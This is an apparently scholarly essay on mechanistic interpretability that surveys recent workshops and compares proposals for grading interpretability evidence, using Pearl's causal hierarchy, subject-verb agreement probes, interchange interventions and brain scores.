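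The main mechanistic interpretability workshop has widened its definition of the subject. In 2024, Barez, Chan and colleagues described it in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability* as "reverse-engineering trained neural networks" to understand their algorithms and internal structure. The next year's organizers (Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, 2025) welcomed any paper that helps people use a network's internal states to understand it, and promised "an expansive view" of what would count. This moved the workshop toward what Saphra and Wiegreffe call the broad technical sense of the term. The 2026 call, *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026*, invited work on "all aspects" of the field, from new tools to applications and theory.

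The 2025 mechanistic interpretability workshop attracted more than 600 people. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno designed the 2026 program to encourage debate between "pragmatic and ambitious approaches" (*Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*). Pragmatic work aims at practical results, while ambitious work tries to reverse-engineer whole networks. This debate divides the mechanistic community, and a linguist or a neuroscientist could take either side.

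Regional meetings are less specialized. The first New England Mechanistic Interpretability (NEMI) workshop, in 2024, included a panel on keeping AI safe and a talk on whether different networks converge on the same representations, which is close to the questions neuroscientists study with RSA. For the third workshop, in August 2026, NEMI listed probes, circuits and feature attribution among its topics and invited work on "all aspects of interpretability". Boston University's *BU Hosts The 3rd New England Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop* (2026) reports over 100 submissions and nearly 300 attendees. A panel discussed what interpretability and the natural sciences could learn from each other. The two sponsors were Goodfire, an interpretability company, and the Enigma Project, a Stanford initiative in computational neuroscience and AI.

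The exchange also went the other way. The New England NLP Meeting Series' *Accepted Work* for its 2025 meeting of language researchers includes a talk on using circuits to help edit a model's knowledge and an award-winning paper that offers a "mechanistic view" of how later training changes a model. The Interplay Workshop's 2025 program, *Schedule (Friday, October 10th @ Room 518C)*, lists Wiegreffe and the developer of the structural probe, John Hewitt, as invited speakers. It also includes Boguraev and colleagues' interventions on filler-gap sentences and a paper on where models represent personas. The 2025 CogInterp workshop's *Accepted Papers* include a study that uses cognitive models of human choice to interpret how language models trade off values.

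Some researchers now have training in more than one of these fields. Aaron Mueller, who led the work on MIB, bases language modeling methods on "causal and linguistic principles", according to UMass' *Machine Learning and Friends Lunch*. He was a postdoctoral fellow at Northeastern University and the Technion, where Belinkov works. In a 2026 course from David Bau's lab at Northeastern, each team combined a doctoral student from another field with computer scientists to study how language models encode that field's concepts. According to the course description, interpretability research often neglects this area, so linguistics may still be unusual in having supplied so many of its questions.

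Researchers who share a workshop program listen to each other but don't necessarily accept the same evidence. The 2026 BlackboxNLP workshop came closer to addressing that difference. Its *Call for Papers* listed decoding, mechanistic interpretability and techniques borrowed from neuroscience among its topics, and included a special track for repeating well-known results with proper controls, such as random baselines. Zhang and Bowman had presented their comparison of trained and untrained networks at the first BlackboxNLP workshop, eight years earlier.

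## Proposals for a common scale of evidence

A random baseline can show that a result is not an artifact, but researchers from different traditions cannot use it to determine what the result means. It should be possible to rank probes, interchange interventions and brain scores if they answer the same question, but if they answer different questions, a ranking may only reflect which question its designers care about. Most of the recent attempts to rank the evidence start from causal inference.

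### Pearl's three levels

Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, sorts questions into three levels. Association concerns what seeing one thing suggests about another. Sales records are enough to show that customers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss. Intervention concerns what happens if someone acts. Sales records alone cannot show what doubling the price would do, because earlier price rises may have happened under other conditions. Counterfactuals concern what would have happened in a particular case, such as whether a headache would have gone away without the aspirin. In symbols, the three levels are

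P(y | x)

P(y | do(x))

P(y_x | x′, y′)

The "do" means that someone sets x instead of observing it. The last expression is the probability that the outcome would have been y if x had happened, given that x′ happened and the outcome was y′. Information from one level is not enough to answer questions at a higher level.

In an earlier example, a unit tracks the number of the most recent noun, but the model does not use this unit because it makes the verb agree with the subject. Suppose half of all subjects are plural, and the last noun has the same number as the subject in 90 percent of sentences. The unit is then strongly associated with the verb, since the model outputs "are" 90 percent of the time when the unit signals "plural". But if a researcher sets the unit to "plural" in every sentence, the intervention has no effect, and the model still outputs "are" 50 percent of the time.

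### Matching claims to evidence

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses Pearl's levels to decide what a study may claim. One of its examples is a model that refuses harmful requests. If a probe predicts refusals from a layer's activations, researchers may say that refusal is decodable there, but not that the layer computes it. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, they may say so for the prompts they tested. This result does not entitle them to say that they have found the refusal mechanism, or that the intervention will work on new kinds of prompts.

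Evidence at the right level must also rule out rival answers. Joshi and colleagues compare this to telling apart two iron filings, only one of which is magnetized. Looking at them or weighing them won't reveal the difference, but a magnet will. Similarly, researchers can tell whether a direction in a network stands for sentiment or topic only if they have texts in which one changes without the other.

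In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them. In 53.5 percent of the claims they could score, the wording could suggest a higher level than the method reached. Most often, researchers had patched activations and then written that a component "performs" a task or that they had found "the circuit". The rate was nearly the same in abstracts as elsewhere, so lack of space does not explain the mismatch.

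The figure depends heavily on how one reads a few common words. Joshi and colleagues assigned "encodes" to the counterfactual level, although many researchers use it to mean only "is decodable from". When they reclassified 12 claims that rested only on such conventions, the share fell to 47.0 percent. Language models did the initial coding, and agreement among seven models on the level of each claim was only moderate. Joshi and colleagues also counted "the circuit" as counterfactual because it implies that no other circuit would suffice. But the counterfactual level, the third in Pearl's hierarchy, concerns particular cases, and they say elsewhere that uniqueness is a separate problem.

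A scale also does not prevent researchers from misreading a result. Joshi and colleagues write that erasing part-of-speech information hardly affected BERT's predictions, but in the amnesic probing study, erasing it harmed the predictions far more than removing the same number of random directions.

### Counterfactuals in a network

Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims about language models largely unverifiable without further assumptions. This is too pessimistic for many experiments, because researchers can rerun a network on the same sentence with one activation changed.

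According to *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2025), everyone agrees that if a model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, researchers can find out what it would have answered to a different prompt by running that prompt. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) makes the more general point that in a fully deterministic causal model, the results of interventions determine the counterfactuals. Patching can therefore show what a deterministic network would have done with a particular sentence.

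Researchers disagree about how to determine an intervention's effect when a model samples words from its predicted probabilities. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) keeps the random draw fixed and computes what the model would have produced with the intervention. Beckers argues that the right general method is to make a new random draw after the intervention, and that keeping the draw fixed favors outputs close to the original, which is useful only for some purposes. Subject-verb agreement tests avoid this dispute because they compare the probabilities of "are" and "is" without sampling a word.

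Average effects can hide effects in individual cases. If a patch raises the score of "are" by 2 in one sentence and lowers it by 2 in another, its average effect is zero. Researchers can solve this by reporting the effect for each sentence. But rerunning one patch, however many times, cannot rule out that another component could have had the same effect.

### From causal relevance to organization

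Pearl's levels do not distinguish between finding that a component matters and finding out what it does. Hu and colleagues divide the path to a mechanism into smaller steps. For subject-verb agreement, their six principles lead to these questions:

- **Measurement:** Would the result change with a different probe, kind of ablation or score?
- **Explanatory object:** Does a neuron, a direction or a whole circuit carry the subject's number?
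- **Use:** Does the model use the number that a probe can decode?
- **Causal role:** Does a component store the number, move it or use it to choose the verb?
- **Organization:** How do these components depend on one another?
- **Invariance:** What stays the same with other sentences, or in a model trained from different random weights?

Neuroscientists have had trouble inferring a brain region's role in a behavior from evidence that the region is relevant to it. Briefly silencing one region in zebra finches disrupts their singing at once, but the birds recover after permanent damage to that region. The sudden silencing also disturbs other areas that receive the region's signals, so the immediate effect does not show what the region itself contributes.

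Finding out how components are organized may take several interventions. In mice, activity in both halves of a motor area predicts an upcoming movement. When researchers briefly silenced one half, its activity quickly returned to its earlier pattern, but when they silenced both, the pattern did not return before the movement was due. They needed both experiments to conclude that either half can maintain the plan and restore it in the other.

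Hu and colleagues do not expect every study to answer all six questions or to address them in order. A later answer can change an earlier one. They cite evidence that some circuits keep roughly the same algorithm across training and model sizes while the components that carry it out change. In such cases the algorithm is a better unit of explanation than the components.

Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, start from the finished explanation and ask what it should contain. They use a version of Marr's levels with four parts, which they illustrate with how a model recalls that Paris is the capital of France:

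1. The computational problem is to complete a fact, given a subject ("France") and a relation ("capital").
2. One possible algorithm raises the scores of words associated with the subject, the relation and the two together, then combines the scores. "France" might favor "Paris" and "wine", and "capital" might favor "Paris" and "Rome", so "Paris" wins.
3. The primitives are the basic operations, such as a lookup that detects a pattern and returns information associated with it.
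4. The implementation consists of the parts of the network that perform the lookup, such as MLPs.

Each part constrains the others. An algorithm cannot explain a network whose components cannot carry it out, and a list of important components is incomplete without the steps they perform. Vilas and colleagues suggest that this is why knowing where a model stores a fact did not tell researchers where to edit it. The researchers had located MLPs that mattered but had not worked out how the whole process produced the answer.

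Vilas and colleagues also call for severe tests, which a false hypothesis would probably fail. Many probing results do not meet this requirement. For example, a large probe that does almost as well on random labels as on real parts of speech would probably have succeeded even if the network had learned no grammar.

### The cabinet example on the scale

Suppose researchers obtain five positive results for a model given the text "The keys to the cabinet". The first column of the table lists the results, and the second gives each result's level in Pearl's hierarchy.

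| Result | Level | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| A probe recovers the subject's number at "cabinet" | Association | The number is decodable there | Whether the model uses it |
| The model prefers "are" after "keys" and "is" after "key" | Intervention on the input | Changing the subject changes the preferred verb | How the model does it |
| Ablating some units causes agreement errors | Intervention on the network | The units matter for agreement under this kind of ablation | What they contribute |
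| Swapping in the state from a singular subject changes "are" to "is", as predicted | Intervention on the network | On these inputs, the state acts as the subject's number | Whether another algorithm predicts the same effects |
| The model and readers' brains treat the same sentences as similar | Association | The two share some of their geometry | Whether number explains the match, and whether either system uses it |

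Three of the results involve interventions, but they support different explanations. The minimal pair is on a higher level than the probe but does not show where the model stores the number. Ablation and the interchange intervention are on the same level, but only the interchange intervention tests a specific role. A single ranking would hide these differences, so researchers should state both a result's level and the question it answers.

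### Several kinds of explanation

Some philosophers of science doubt that a network has one correct explanation. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) rejects the search for what it calls the "One True Decomposition". Biologists study ecosystems, organs, cells and molecules without treating any one of these as the real level. One neuroscientist can treat a neuron's firing as a single step, while another explains it by the opening and closing of ion channels. By the same reasoning, two sparse autoencoders that divide a network's features differently may both be useful, one for controlling outputs and the other for detecting deception.

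This position, called explanatory pluralism, accepts many explanations but not all of them. Williams and colleagues judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. They also oppose sharply dividing behavior from mechanism, since unusual errors can reveal which algorithm a model uses.

Kästner and Crook agree in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* that no single method suits every purpose. A user choosing between two classifiers may need only a list of the features that influenced each decision. But they argue that even many such local explanations do not explain the whole system. The image model CLIP, for example, classified an apple as a phone when someone stuck a "phone" label on it. Highlighting the label would show what influenced the answer, but not why the label outweighed the fruit. Researchers could explain and predict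 the mistake once they had found neurons in CLIP that respond to both images and text. Kästner and Crook therefore want mechanistic research in addition to local methods, especially where safety is at stake.

### Is there a short description to find?

All these proposals assume that more evidence can lead to an explanation that people can grasp. Lillicrap and Kording question this assumption for networks trained on complicated tasks. They consider a compact description necessary for understanding, and suggest that a good one would let people skip training a network and directly write a program that recognizes images or plays Go.

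Lillicrap and Kording use what adults know about balloons as an example of knowledge that cannot be shortened. No general rule implies that balloons are made of rubber or foil, or that clowns often hold them. They also reject a comparison between brains and gases, which physicists can describe by temperature and pressure without following each atom. Atoms in a gas are interchangeable, while each neuron in a brain may be unique and shaped by a lifetime of experience.

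Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, they argue that the complexity of networks conceals regularities, and they look for mathematical laws that predict broad quantities, such as how performance changes with model size. Like Lillicrap and Kording, they focus on the training process. They compare their program to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology, and expect the two to help each other. Such a law could predict a model's overall error rate without explaining why the model outputs "are" after "The keys to the cabinet".

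The compactness objection is strongest against plans to explain a whole model. A behavior such as grammatical agreement may have a short explanation even if the model's knowledge of balloons does not. Researchers can learn how much of a network such explanations cover only by looking for them one behavior at a time.

### A predictive modeler's objection

Someone who judges models by their predictions can accept Pearl's logic and still object to a scale that ranks intervention above association. Pearl's hierarchy classifies questions by the information needed to answer them, but it does not rank them by importance. An interchange intervention on a language model cannot show whether the model's activations predict brain responses, so a brain score is not simply a weaker substitute for an intervention.

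The higher levels also include the lower ones only if a researcher has a complete causal model. A researcher who has swapped activations in 1,000 pairs of sentences does not necessarily know how the model behaves on ordinary text. Accurate predictions for thousands of varied stimuli may test an account more broadly than interventions on one type of sentence.

This defense works for the claim that a network predicts brain responses. The claim that the network also shows how the brain produces those responses is causal. A high score can be part of the evidence for this causal claim, but the claim also needs support from interventions or from assumptions that researchers can examine.

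### Rules that all sides could accept

*Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) proposes a rule that does not require a common theory of explanation. Researchers should state whether a claim is causal, how it follows from the evidence, and what assumptions that inference requires. They should also test at least one assumption and say how the conclusion would change if that assumption failed. Researchers who use patching, for instance, may be assuming that the patch does not activate a pathway the model normally leaves unused.

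Lin and Liu audited ten papers and found none with a section devoted to such assumptions. They report the same for another 30, but the coders of that sample worked from titles and abstracts, so they could not tell what the main texts contained. The rule is reasonable however many papers have such a section, and a predictive modeler who makes no causal claim can follow it by stating that.

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) suggests letter grades for claims, and a language model that checks whether a written explanation of a circuit contains the required kinds of evidence. This check could help reviewers notice a missing control. A common grade would be harder to agree on, because someone would have to decide how to weigh a prediction of brain activity against a successful activation swap.

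Researchers in all three traditions could accept the demands to word claims carefully, disclose measurement choices and test on new inputs without accepting a common ranking of evidence. They could also agree to severe tests, since each tradition already has some. Probing researchers use random labels, causal modelers run alignment search on networks with random weights, and neuroscientists check brain scores against features shifted in time.
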